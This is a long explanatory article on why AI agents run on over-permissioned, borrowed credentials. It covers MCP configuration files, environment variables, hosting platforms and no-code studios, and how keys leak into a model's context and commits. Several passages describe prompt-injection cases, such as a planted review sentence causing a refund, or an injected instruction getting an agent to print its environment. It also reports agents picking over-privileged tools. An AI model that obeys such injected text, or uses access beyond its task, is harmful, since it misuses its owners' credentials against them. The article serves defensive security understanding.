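# Over-permissioned credentials in AI agents: why agents run on their builders' keys and catch-all tokens

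## Credentials, permissions and how an agent uses them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a mailbox, query a sales database or refund a customer. Most of these actions take place inside another service, which acts only on requests that carry a credential. A credential is any secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to the service who sent the request.

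A credential is over-permissioned when it allows more than the job requires. The problem is much older than AI, but agents have made it more important because many of them use a key that somebody made for another purpose, often the developer's own token or a demo key that nobody replaced before launch. How much this matters depends on what happens between a user's request and the agent's action.

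### One tool call from start to finish

An online shop might have a support agent that can issue refunds, a use listed among the examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. A customer writes that her parcel never arrived.

1. The shop's program sends her message to the model, together with a list of the tools on offer. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
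2. The model returns a structured request with the name of a tool, say `submit_refund`, and its arguments, here an order number and an amount.
3. The shop's program reads this output, builds an ordinary web request to the payment service and attaches the shop's credential.
4. The payment service checks the credential and, if the check succeeds, pays the money back.
5. The program hands the result to the model, which either writes a reply to the customer or calls another tool.

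In this process, the model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*; it receives each tool's description and each call's result, but not the code that runs in between. Even when a tool such as web search runs on Anthropic's servers instead of the customer's, the model only emits the request. The credential is used at step 3, so the model doesn't need to see it in this basic design. In practice it often can, for instance when the key is stored in an environment variable.

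Step 3 usually adds one line to the request. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, recommends a header that consists of the word "Bearer" and a string of characters. That string is the bearer token, a credential that works without further proof of identity. By the standard's definition, anyone who holds the token can use it in any way that any other holder can.

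The payment service therefore receives a token, an order number and an amount, but not the customer's message or the model's reasons for the refund. Suppose the parcel did arrive, and the model issued the refund because it had read a sentence planted in a product review telling it to refund that order. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in something it reads as an instruction. The request that reaches the payment service can be identical to a legitimate one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that with a static key the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Some newer tokens require the caller to prove that it also holds a cryptographic key. This hinders a thief who has copied the token, but it does not show that the model chose the tool for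 an approved purpose.

The logs have the same gap. SC Media, a trade publication, gives the example of an entry that records that an agent's account called an expenses service, but not whose expense claim triggered the call.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

The check at step 4 consists of authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines what that caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates authorization with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline's computer should refuse that list to a reservation agent even when it is certain who he is.

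Web services use different error codes for failed authentication and insufficient permission. Under Jones and Hardt's rules, an expired, revoked or malformed token should produce a 401 error. A valid token should produce a 403 error if its scope (the set of actions and resources that a credential permits) is too small for the request. MDN's *401 Unauthorized*, a reference page for web developers, makes the same distinction between the two codes. The official name of 401 is "Unauthorized", although it mostly signals failed authentication. A request that passes both checks goes through, regardless of why the model made it.

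The credentials that agents carry come in a few common forms:

- An API key is a fixed string that a program sends to a service with each request, usually valid until someone revokes it. It tends to stand for a whole account.
- A personal access token is a key that a person generates for their own account, so that a script can act without their password. Its permissions are that person's, or whatever part of them the person selected.
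- An OAuth token comes out of a standard by which a user grants an application limited access without handing over a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes both this arrangement and one in which the application obtains access on its own behalf.
- A service account is an account that belongs to a program and not to a person. The program still needs a key or token to log in to it.

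An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a running program and, by default, to any programs that program starts. It is a place to store a credential, not a type of credential. Developers learn early to keep keys there. For example, the sample request in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, a page from 2024, fills its key header from a variable called `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`.

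### What over-permission means

Over-permission consists of the permissions an agent has been granted but doesn't need for its task. If the task is to summarise this morning's messages and the agent's token allows it to read, send and delete mail, the permissions to send and delete are excess.

The permissions a credential grants are easy to look up, at least in principle, but the permissions an agent needs depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the add-on instructions and scripts known as agent skills, defines an action as over-privileged when it falls outside the authority that the user's prompt conveys or when the task can be done without it. Collecting local configuration files may therefore be appropriate for one request and unjustified for the next, even when the skill and its code are the same.

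*PRISM* (2026) tries to measure by experiment how much a task needs each tool. It defines a tool's necessity as the drop in the probability of success when that tool is removed. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty tools have more than a million subsets. *PRISM* therefore tests a selection of subsets and trains a model to estimate whether the task could succeed with any other.

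Most published figures come from a cruder method, counting the permissions that went unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that run on that code-hosting site, had more privilege than they required. Neither figure is about AI agents. The first also treats unused permissions as unneeded, although some, such as permission to restore a backup, are essential but rarely used. Such exceptions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

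The danger of a credential depends first on everything it permits, including what the task needs, because an agent can misuse those permissions too. Ordinary scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` does not restrict the recipient or the content, so an agent whose only job is to email invoices to customers has permission to email anything to anyone.

A second measure is how long the credential stays valid. The sample access token in Jones and Hardt expires after an hour, whereas an API key may still work months after it leaks. But the sample response containing that access token also includes a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens, so anyone who steals both may keep access well beyond the hour.

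The third measure is who or what can read the credential or trigger its use. Anyone who reads a bearer token can copy it and use it from anywhere, so Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are very likely to log. Triggering is easier to overlook. A person who can message the agent or plant text where the model will read it may get the credential used without ever seeing it. Hiding the key doesn't prevent this, and neither does a short token lifetime if the agent's program fetches a new token whenever it needs one.

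### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard answer to excess permissions is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to agents and conclude that an agent should give up any extra right as soon as the action that required it is over.

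The 1975 paper also sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. According to *PRISM*, mainstream agent software does something close to this: it grants authorization once per session, shows the model every tool from the connected servers, and makes no further judgment while the agent runs.

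Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that the trouble is unimportant or already under control. By that standard, a broad key is a reason to examine what could steer the program that holds it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic case of a program led to misuse its permissions, in a story Hardy calls "nearly true". At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of statistics on how people used the programming language. That file was in the compiler's own system directory, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One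 user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler holding both its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. The term "confused deputy" now means a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. An agent that holds its builder's key and takes instructions from other people is in the same position as the compiler.

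The compiler needed to write to one file but had a licence for the whole directory, so a narrower licence would have saved the billing records. It would not have protected the statistics file, which Hardy mentions in passing also needs protection. Even if the licence had covered only that file, a user could have named it as the destination for debugging output and ruined the statistics. Removing excess permissions limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it keeps. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. To send debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

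### Why fixed code can hold a broad key with less risk

Many ordinary programs run on keys that are far too broad, usually without harm. For example, a script that counts the previous day's orders every night might log in to the database with an administrator's key, which would allow it to delete every table. But the script contains only one query, so that is all it runs. It can take only actions that are both in its code and permitted by its key, and an engineer can see which actions are in the code by reading it. The excess permissions become dangerous if someone steals the key or alters the script.

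If an agent holds the same key and has a tool that runs whatever database query the model writes, the key's permissions are the only limit on what it can do. Which query the model writes depends on all the text it has read so far, some of which may come from strangers. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources defined in advance, with an agent, which picks its tools as it goes and lets untrusted output influence its later choices. *PRISM* argues that the same excess permission does more damage in an agent because an outsider can hijack the agent's sequence of steps.

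An agent can choose a tool with more privileges than it needs even when no outsider is influencing it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose the over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

The difference between fixed programs and agents is one of degree. Hardy's compiler was fixed code, yet a user could make it misuse its permissions against its owner's interests by supplying a single file name. A builder can also fix much of an agent's behaviour in code. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. For example, if the customer has already selected an order from a menu, `submit_refund` should take no arguments, and the program should supply the order number. The model can then decide whether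 to refund that order, but it cannot choose a different one. An agent with only such tools is fairly close to the nightly script, while one with a command line or a web browser is much further from it.

Open-ended tools also make it hard to specify the right permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent's task is defined only by a request in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and lists of work to do. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access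 to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs access to the comment box.

Nobody knows either set of permissions until the user types the request, but the builder has usually chosen the credential long before. A single credential for every request must cover everything any of them might need, and most of those permissions will be surplus for any one request.

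## How a builder's key ends up in a deployed agent

Which credential the builder chooses depends largely on where the agent runs. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Who creates the credential | Where it sits | Whose permissions it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | The developer, earlier, for their own work | Saved logins, files and environment variables on that machine | The developer's |
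| MCP server with a pasted key | Whoever sets up the server | A configuration file or `.env` file | Those of the account that issued the key, minus any its creator left out |
| Agent on a hosting platform | Someone on the team that deploys it | The platform's settings, then the running agent's environment variables | Those of a person or a service account, depending on the key |
| Agent from a no-code studio | An employee, often outside engineering | The studio's servers | The employee's, or those of a shared account |

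### The developer's own logins

A coding agent such as Claude Code runs in the developer's terminal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can help with anything the developer can do from the command line. The operating system treats it like any other program the developer starts. Suppose the developer logged in to GitHub's command-line tool last month. When the agent runs that tool to propose a code change, the tool uses the saved login, and GitHub treats the request as the developer's. Nobody created a key for the agent or decided what it should be allowed to do.

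The agent can use the login without reading it. By default, GitHub's tool keeps its token in the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store for secrets. Oliveira and Fiser's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* praises this as good practice. Keychain storage makes the token harder to steal from the disk, but the tool still fetches the token for any program that runs one of its commands as the developer.

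Of the agents that Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, found among its customers, 68.6% were local agents of this kind. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 22.2% of local agents have direct access to databases or other data sources, and 9.8% use three or more identities. The company doesn't say how many customers or agents these figures cover.

### A key pasted into a configuration file

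Many agents reach other services through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to an agent and often holds the credential for the service behind them. Anthropic released the MCP standard in November 2024. The application that contains the agent starts a local MCP server on the user's machine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that this server runs under the user's identity and with the application's environment variables.

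GitHub's official server is a typical case. Before installing it, GitHub tells users to create a personal access token and "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools." It recommends keeping the token in an environment variable, which the user can set directly or through a `.env` file, a text file of names and values. A desktop application's configuration, modelled on GitHub's quickstart but with a dummy token and a shortened program name, looks like this:

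```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "-i", "--rm",
        "-e", "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN",
        "github-mcp-server"
      ],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "dummy-token-for-illustration"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When the application opens, it reads this file and starts the server with the token in its environment. The server attaches the token to its requests to GitHub. Once the user replaces the dummy value with a real token, anyone who can read the file can use that token.

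The configuration file doesn't have to contain the credential itself. In GitHub's example for the code editor VS Code, the file contains a placeholder and the editor asks the user for the token, so colleagues can share the configuration without sharing the credential. Other applications made this harder. Oliveira and Fiser found no way to make Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, fetch a secret from a vault, so they wrote a script that fetches the secret and then starts the server.

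The files were often poorly protected. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* describes a Claude Desktop configuration file on a Mac that every user and program on the machine could read. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (2025), Winterford, Vakil and colleagues at the identity company Okta report the same default permissions for Claude Desktop and for the code editors Cursor and VS Code. Trail of Bits also found tools that let users type a key into the chat and rely on the model to pass it on. The key remains in the conversation history, which some applications saved in equally readable files.

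Early examples helped to spread the practice. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the identity security company Astrix, found that almost all the sample servers published with MCP used broad credentials that never expired. The official examples later improved, but by then many developers had copied them. Configuration files have also become the normal way to connect servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) surveyed 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. Not all of these files contain keys, since some servers need none.

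GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 were valid credentials (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The valid ones vary widely in their value to a thief. About a third are keys for the web search and scraping services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, which a thief can mostly use to run up a bill. Another 14% are database connection strings, which may give access to a company's records.

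Sometimes the key belongs to the author of a component rather than the person who installs it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found credentials written directly into the code, documentation or configuration of 107 published agent skills. Anyone who downloads one of these skills also receives its author's credential.

### Keys in a hosting platform's settings

An agent that must run while its builder's laptop is closed usually moves to a hosting platform. The team enters names and values on the platform's settings page, and the platform passes them to the agent as environment variables. When a Claude Code cloud session starts, for example, Anthropic copies the values into ordinary environment variables, which any command the agent runs can read. Anthropic advises against putting API keys there, because these cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets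 and everyone who uses an environment can read its values.

A session also keeps the values it started with, so replacing a key in the settings doesn't change the key that running sessions use. To cut off access immediately, the team has to revoke the old key at the service that issued it.

The same product handles GitHub logins more cautiously. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, a customer's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers and never enter a session in the environments Anthropic hosts, though the session can still work with the customer's code. A key the team enters as an environment variable has no such protection.

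A text field for an environment variable doesn't show whether a key belongs to a service account made for the agent or to the engineer filling in the form. Often the team alone decides which key to use. Token Security found that 81% of agents deployed on the major clouds use frameworks that their teams manage themselves. Some cloud platforms also give an agent a default role, with permissions that nobody on the team selected.

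### Connections made in a no-code studio

A no-code studio lets an employee build an agent by describing its job and choosing its data sources from a menu. OpenAI's custom GPTs and Microsoft's Copilot agents are the most common agents of this kind among Token Security's customers. To connect the agent to another service, the employee either pastes in an API key or logs in to the service and approves access through OAuth. The studio stores the key or OAuth token and uses it when the agent calls that service.

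Token Security gives the example of a sales manager who builds a custom GPT with an administrator's key for Salesforce, a customer database, and shares the GPT with the whole sales department. The manager has, possibly without noticing, made an access decision that would normally involve the security team. Colleagues who use the agent may not know which credential it uses.

Software for security teams works in much the same way. Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for investigating attacks, connects to other companies' products through plugins. Winterford and colleagues explain that if a plugin uses an API key, an administrator creates a long-lived token in the other product, typically under a user or service account, and uploads it to Microsoft's servers. Copilot then sends that token with every request to the product.

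### From prototype to production

A single key can pass through several of these arrangements, as in the example of the online shop's refund agent. The example is invented, but it draws on practices that security companies describe.

1. An engineer builds the prototype on her laptop. Her environment already contains an API key for the payment service, which she created months ago to investigate failed payments. It permits refunds, but it also lets her read every customer's payment history. She could create a key for the service's test system that permits only refunds. The old key works, so she uses it.
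2. A colleague wants to try the prototype. The engineer copies the key into a `.env` file and sends it to him in a chat message. She could have asked him to create his own key, or put a new one in the company's secrets vault. Now there are two more copies, one of them in the chat history.
3. The demonstration goes well, and the team moves the agent to a hosting platform. The colleague copies the values from the `.env` file into the settings page. Replacing the key would be easiest here, because the program looks it up by name and would accept one from a new service account without any change to the code. For the same reason, nothing fails when the value is still the engineer's.
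4. Before launch, the team checks that refunds reach the right customers. Nobody checks which account the agent uses, although the payment service's log shows the engineer's name beside every test refund.
5. The shop asks for a feature that lets the agent cancel subscriptions. The team could create a separate key for it. Somebody adds the permission to the existing key instead, and the engineer's other scripts gain it as well.
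6. The engineer moves to another department and no longer needs access to payments. Revoking her key would now stop refunds for customers and break her old scripts, so the team leaves it active.

DataRobot's *Your agents are using your credentials, and that is the problem* describes the difficulty at the sixth step: the team cannot switch off the agent alone, because the person and other programs use the same key. If the engineer had left the company, the key might have been deleted with her account. Winterford and colleagues note that deleting an account often deletes the tokens created under it, which breaks whatever depended on them. The team would then have to replace the key during an outage, when the quickest fix may be to use another employee's key.

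The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* calls the result "Ephemeral project, permanent credential." Evidence from outside AI suggests that keys do last for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Those secrets had leaked, so their owners had more reason to replace them than the shop's team did.

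It is unclear how many production agents got their credentials this way. DataRobot, which sells software for building agents, calls borrowed credentials "the default state of most agent deployments today" but offers no data. Token Security writes that production agents are the only type that explicitly requires its own service identity, because they have no human identity to inherit. This is true of a login saved on a laptop, which stays behind when the agent moves, but it is less convincing for an API key, which usually works from any machine that has a copy.

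### How common static keys are

The Astrix study from October 2025 examined which credentials MCP servers require. Skverer's team searched GitHub for signs of an MCP server, such as code that imports the official MCP libraries. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the team combined many searches, sorted by stars, a rough measure of popularity, and collected 5,205 repositories. They downloaded each repository's README, the page that explains what a project does and how to install it, and asked a language model whether it described a real server, what type of credential the server used and how the server received it.

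According to the model's answers, 88% of servers need credentials:

- 53% use API keys or access tokens;
- 8.5% use OAuth;
- 26.4% mention credentials of a type the model couldn't identify.

Even if every server in the third group used OAuth, static credentials would still lead by 53% to about 35%. The finding that static keys dominate therefore holds, provided the model classified the other servers correctly, but the 8.5% figure for OAuth could be far too low. Skverer himself suspects that the 88% figure is inaccurate, partly because a README can mention credentials in passing. Around 30% of the repositories also turned out not to be real servers, which leaves fewer than 4,000.

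Astrix also reports that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. That figure excludes access tokens, and it doesn't show where the keys are stored. Along with the study, Astrix released a tool that fetches a secret from a vault and passes it to the server as an environment variable. A server using that tool would be counted the same way as one that loads its keys from a plain text file into environment variables.

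Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, found similar results in a larger collection that included source code as well as documentation. Of 19,402 MCP servers, 9,294 (48%) recommended a `.env` file for passing secrets. Their article is undated, but its chart of the number of servers ends in July 2025.

Both studies examined published code, so they don't measure how servers are used in deployment. Each server counts once, whether it runs in thousands of companies or none. A README also can't show whether a company replaced the suggested token with something safer, or what permissions it gave the token. The range of available servers has also changed since the studies were done. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 in the official MCP registry in August 2026.

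*Agent Authenticator* (2026) still cites the original Astrix figures, which suggests that no newer version of the count is in wide use. The closest measurement from 2026 covers remote MCP servers, which users reach over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 7,973 live servers contacted, 40.55% required no login, 29% accepted a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

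The studies behind the 8.5% and 30% figures focused on different credentials, so the figures don't show a rise in OAuth use. A remote server can involve two credentials: one that the agent presents to the server, and another that the server presents to the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues measured the first, while Astrix focused mainly on the second. A server that asks users to log in through OAuth may still send its builder's static key to the database behind it. A server that requires no login may also hold such a key, in which case anyone who finds the server can use the key.

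Live servers aren't necessarily in serious use either. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations, although one gave access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records. In Padilla's July 2026 scans, 41.6% of the servers in one run had disappeared three days later. Of the 414 servers that Padilla tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, a higher share than Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies selected their servers differently, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend.

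Okta's researchers counted something else, the login methods in Security Copilot plugins. In June 2025, Winterford and colleagues examined the configuration files that other companies had published on GitHub for these plugins:

- 75% supported an API key;
- 20% supported a username and password;
- 5% supported OAuth.

Okta's researchers don't give the number of plugins, and these percentages would fit a sample as small as 20. The files show which methods a plugin supports, but not how many customers installed it. Okta sells the kind of login system that would replace static keys, though its researchers acknowledge that the plugins largely reflect the methods the security products already offered.

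Token Security's figure comes closest to describing actual deployments, because the company examined agents its customers had set up. It found that 51% of the external actions of "agentic chatbots" (chatbots with access to a company's systems) use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. In April 2026 its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, told Help Net Security that a hard-coded key is still the fastest way to "make the demo work" (*AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*).

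That figure is a share of actions, so a chatbot with ten connected actions may count ten times as much as a chatbot with one. Many of the actions may never have run, since 65.4% of these chatbots had not been used since their creation, though their credentials remained active. The other 49% of actions may also rely on borrowed access, because OAuth describes how an agent obtained its token, not whose account the token belongs to. Token Security reports that chatbots also connect through OAuth tokens that belong to a single shared identity.

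## How a key in an environment variable reaches the model

In most of these arrangements, the key ends up in an environment variable. Developers adopted this practice to avoid writing keys directly into source code. Programmers share code with colleagues, back it up and publish it on GitHub, and any key in the code goes with it. Deleting the key later doesn't help much, because Git keeps the old versions. If the program looks up a name such as `PAYMENT_API_KEY` when it starts, the code contains only the name. The same code can then run with a test key on a laptop and a production key on a server.

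Storing a key in an environment variable protects it from people who read the code, but any program that has the variable in its environment can still read the value. That was acceptable for a conventional application because the owner had chosen which programs it would start, and a stranger who could run commands inside it had already broken in. This reasoning fails for an agent with a command line, which routinely runs commands that nobody has reviewed and that a stranger's text may have influenced.

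### From the environment to the model's context

Suppose a team runs a coding agent on a hosting platform and asks it why a program can't connect to the payment service.

1. The platform starts the agent program with `PAYMENT_API_KEY` in its environment.
2. The model decides to check the configuration and asks for the command `env`, which prints every environment variable with its value.
3. The agent program starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands. By default, the shell receives a copy of the agent program's environment.
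4. The shell starts `env`, which receives a copy too, and the output includes the key.
5. The agent program adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the model.

The key is now in the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. Unless the model runs on the team's own machines, the key has also gone to the model provider's servers.

Every step here is normal behaviour. The operating system copies a production key the same way it copies `PATH`, the harmless list of folders where it looks for programs. Other commands can reveal the key less obviously than `env`. A crashing program may print its settings in the error message, and a tool for debugging web requests may show the header containing a bearer token.

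Each program receives its own copy of the environment variables, so the agent program can keep a variable and start the shell without it. Some coding agents have a filter that does this.

### When the agent opens a file

The model can also read a key from a file. Docker, which sells isolated environments for coding agents, describes an agent that has to connect an application to an outside service. The agent opens the project's `.env` file only to look up the key's name, but the value is on the same line, so both enter the context. An agent can pick up a key in the same way when it opens an MCP configuration file to find out why a server won't start.

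From there, Docker explains, the value can get into a generated configuration file, a test or a commit (a saved set of changes to a code project). Nothing in the process distinguishes the real key from the placeholder that should be used instead. Filtering the shell's environment doesn't prevent this, since the file containing the key is still on the disk.

### Using a key and seeing it

A program can use a key without the key appearing in the model's conversation. Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code can log in to Anthropic's service with a key from the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Claude Code needs this key for its own requests to the model, but doesn't have to include it in the conversation. However, if the commands that Claude Code runs inherit the variable, one of them can print the key.

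The model can also use a key without seeing it. It can write a command containing `$PAYMENT_API_KEY`, and the shell replaces the variable's name with its value when the command runs. The payment service receives the key, but only the variable's name appears in the conversation.

According to *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code*, Dotenvx, a tool for managing `.env` files, has a mode that gives Claude Code the real variables but replaces any matching value in the output with "[REDACTED]". This should reduce stray copies of the key, but it doesn't limit what a command can do with it. A command could send the key to another server without printing anything, or print it backwards, which a search for the exact value would miss.

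Once the model has seen the key, it can repeat it elsewhere, such as in a reply to a user, a code comment or a message to another tool.

### The five stages of exposure

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide a credential's exposure into five stages. They work at Corvic AI, which sells a vault for agents' credentials, but the stages apply with or without that product.

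1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret in a user message, prompt template, source file, notebook, tool definition or MCP configuration.
2. **Propagation:** the agent's software copies the secret into places such as the conversation history and logs.
3. **Trigger:** something prompts the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. This may be an injected instruction, a malicious response from a tool or an ordinary mistake by the model.
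4. **Execution:** a service accepts the token and carries out whatever its permissions allow, such as reading, deleting or publishing data.
5. **Persistence:** the token continues to work outside the agent and the company's control.

In the payment example, the output of `env` puts the key in the conversation, and the agent program saves the conversation to disk. The next day an engineer asks the agent to write a public bug report, and the model includes the full `env` output. A stranger finds the key and uses it to issue refunds. The key works from the stranger's computer until somebody at the shop revokes it.

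The paper's description of the introduction stage doesn't mention environment variables, although its experiments look for keys there. The stages can also occur in a different order when the key is in an environment variable, because an injected instruction may prompt the agent to run `env`. The trigger then comes before the key enters the conversation. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of places to intervene than as a timeline.

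Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the first two stages by keeping reusable credentials out of both the model's context and the environment in which the agent runs. Most of the places that collect copies would then receive none. They tested this in a small experiment with Corvic's vault. The last two stages need other measures, because an agent that never sees a key may still be able to use it to delete records.

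### Where copies remain

Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where copies of a secret remain. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives an idea of what these are on a developer's machine. As of 3 June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* described the following:

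- **History:** Codex keeps a history file if the user has enabled history.
- **Logs:** Codex writes log files to a folder on the machine. If a company also exports its logs to a monitoring system, which is off by default, the record of each tool call includes a snippet of the output.
- **Memories:** Codex can store information from old conversations for use in new ones. This feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, it also draws on conversations that involved MCP tools or web searches, unless the user excludes them.
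- **Shell snapshots:** Codex saves a copy of the shell's environment to make repeated commands faster. This is on by default.

A key gets into the history, logs or memories only if it appears in a conversation or a command's output, but a shell snapshot can contain a key that no command has printed. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, reports that the snapshots store API keys in plain text. OpenAI's reference page doesn't mention this or any filtering of the snapshots.

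Developers' machines hold many copies of keys even without agents. In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack used malicious software packages to collect secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. The malware didn't reach agents' memory folders, so the number of copies may be higher.

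With so many copies, a developer who deletes a key from a conversation can't be sure it is gone and still has to revoke it.

### What coding agents pass to their commands

OpenAI and Anthropic handle environment variables differently, and each company's hosted agent handles them differently from the version that runs on a developer's machine. The companies change these settings often, so each description below applies as of the date given.

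On a developer's machine, Codex has a setting called `shell_environment_policy`, which OpenAI described on 3 June 2026. The user first chooses whether commands inherit all variables, a trimmed set or none, and can then remove more by name. For example:

```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = false
exclude = ["AWS_*", "DATABASE_URL", "PGPASSWORD"]
```

The first line of this policy starts with the developer's full environment. The second keeps a built-in filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The third removes Amazon cloud variables and two that often contain database passwords. The third line is necessary because the built-in filter checks only names. It would remove `PAYMENT_API_KEY` and the harmless `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`, but leave `DATABASE_URL` even if the address included a password.

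It is unclear whether this filter is on by default. Vaughan wrote in July 2026 that Codex applies it automatically, but OpenAI's page explains how to keep the filter without giving the default. Codex has also changed its defaults before, from passing commands only a minimal set of variables to passing the full environment. A developer who relies on the filter should therefore set it explicitly.

Claude Code on a developer's machine inherits environment variables from the terminal, as programs ordinarily do. A key the developer has exported there reaches Claude Code and the commands it runs, unless the developer configures something to remove it.

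The hosted versions differ more clearly:

| Product | Secrets while the model works | GitHub login | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Removed after setup | Not covered on the page about secrets | 26 May 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Any value in the environment settings stays readable | Kept outside the session by default | 28 July 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud works in two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and the customer's secrets, for example to download a private software package. Codex then removes the secrets before the model starts work, and by default the model's commands have no internet access. A test that calls a payment service after setup can't use a key that has been removed, so a team that needs such a test may be tempted to supply the key some other way. A setup script could also expose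 a secret to the model by writing it to a file that remains after setup.

Anthropic's cloud sessions have no such phase, so the values a team enters stay readable throughout. GitHub logins are the exception. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` can contain the placeholder `proxy-injected` if the team doesn't enter a GitHub token of its own. A proxy outside the session replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a request goes to GitHub, so a command that prints the variable shows only the placeholder.

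### Secrets in AI-assisted commits

If agents often copied keys from their context into code, some of those keys should turn up in public repositories. GitGuardian searches public GitHub commits for secrets and published its results for 2025 in March 2026. It found 28,649,024 new secrets, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. That was 34% more than in 2024, but the number of commits grew by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly.

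Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, 3.2% compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Docker presents the `.env` problem as the mechanism behind the higher rate. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and states that coding tools doubled the rate of leaks. GitGuardian's data can't establish either claim, for several reasons:

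- GitGuardian counts a commit as co-authored if its message contains a line that names Claude. A person still made the commit, and the line doesn't show who wrote the part with the secret.
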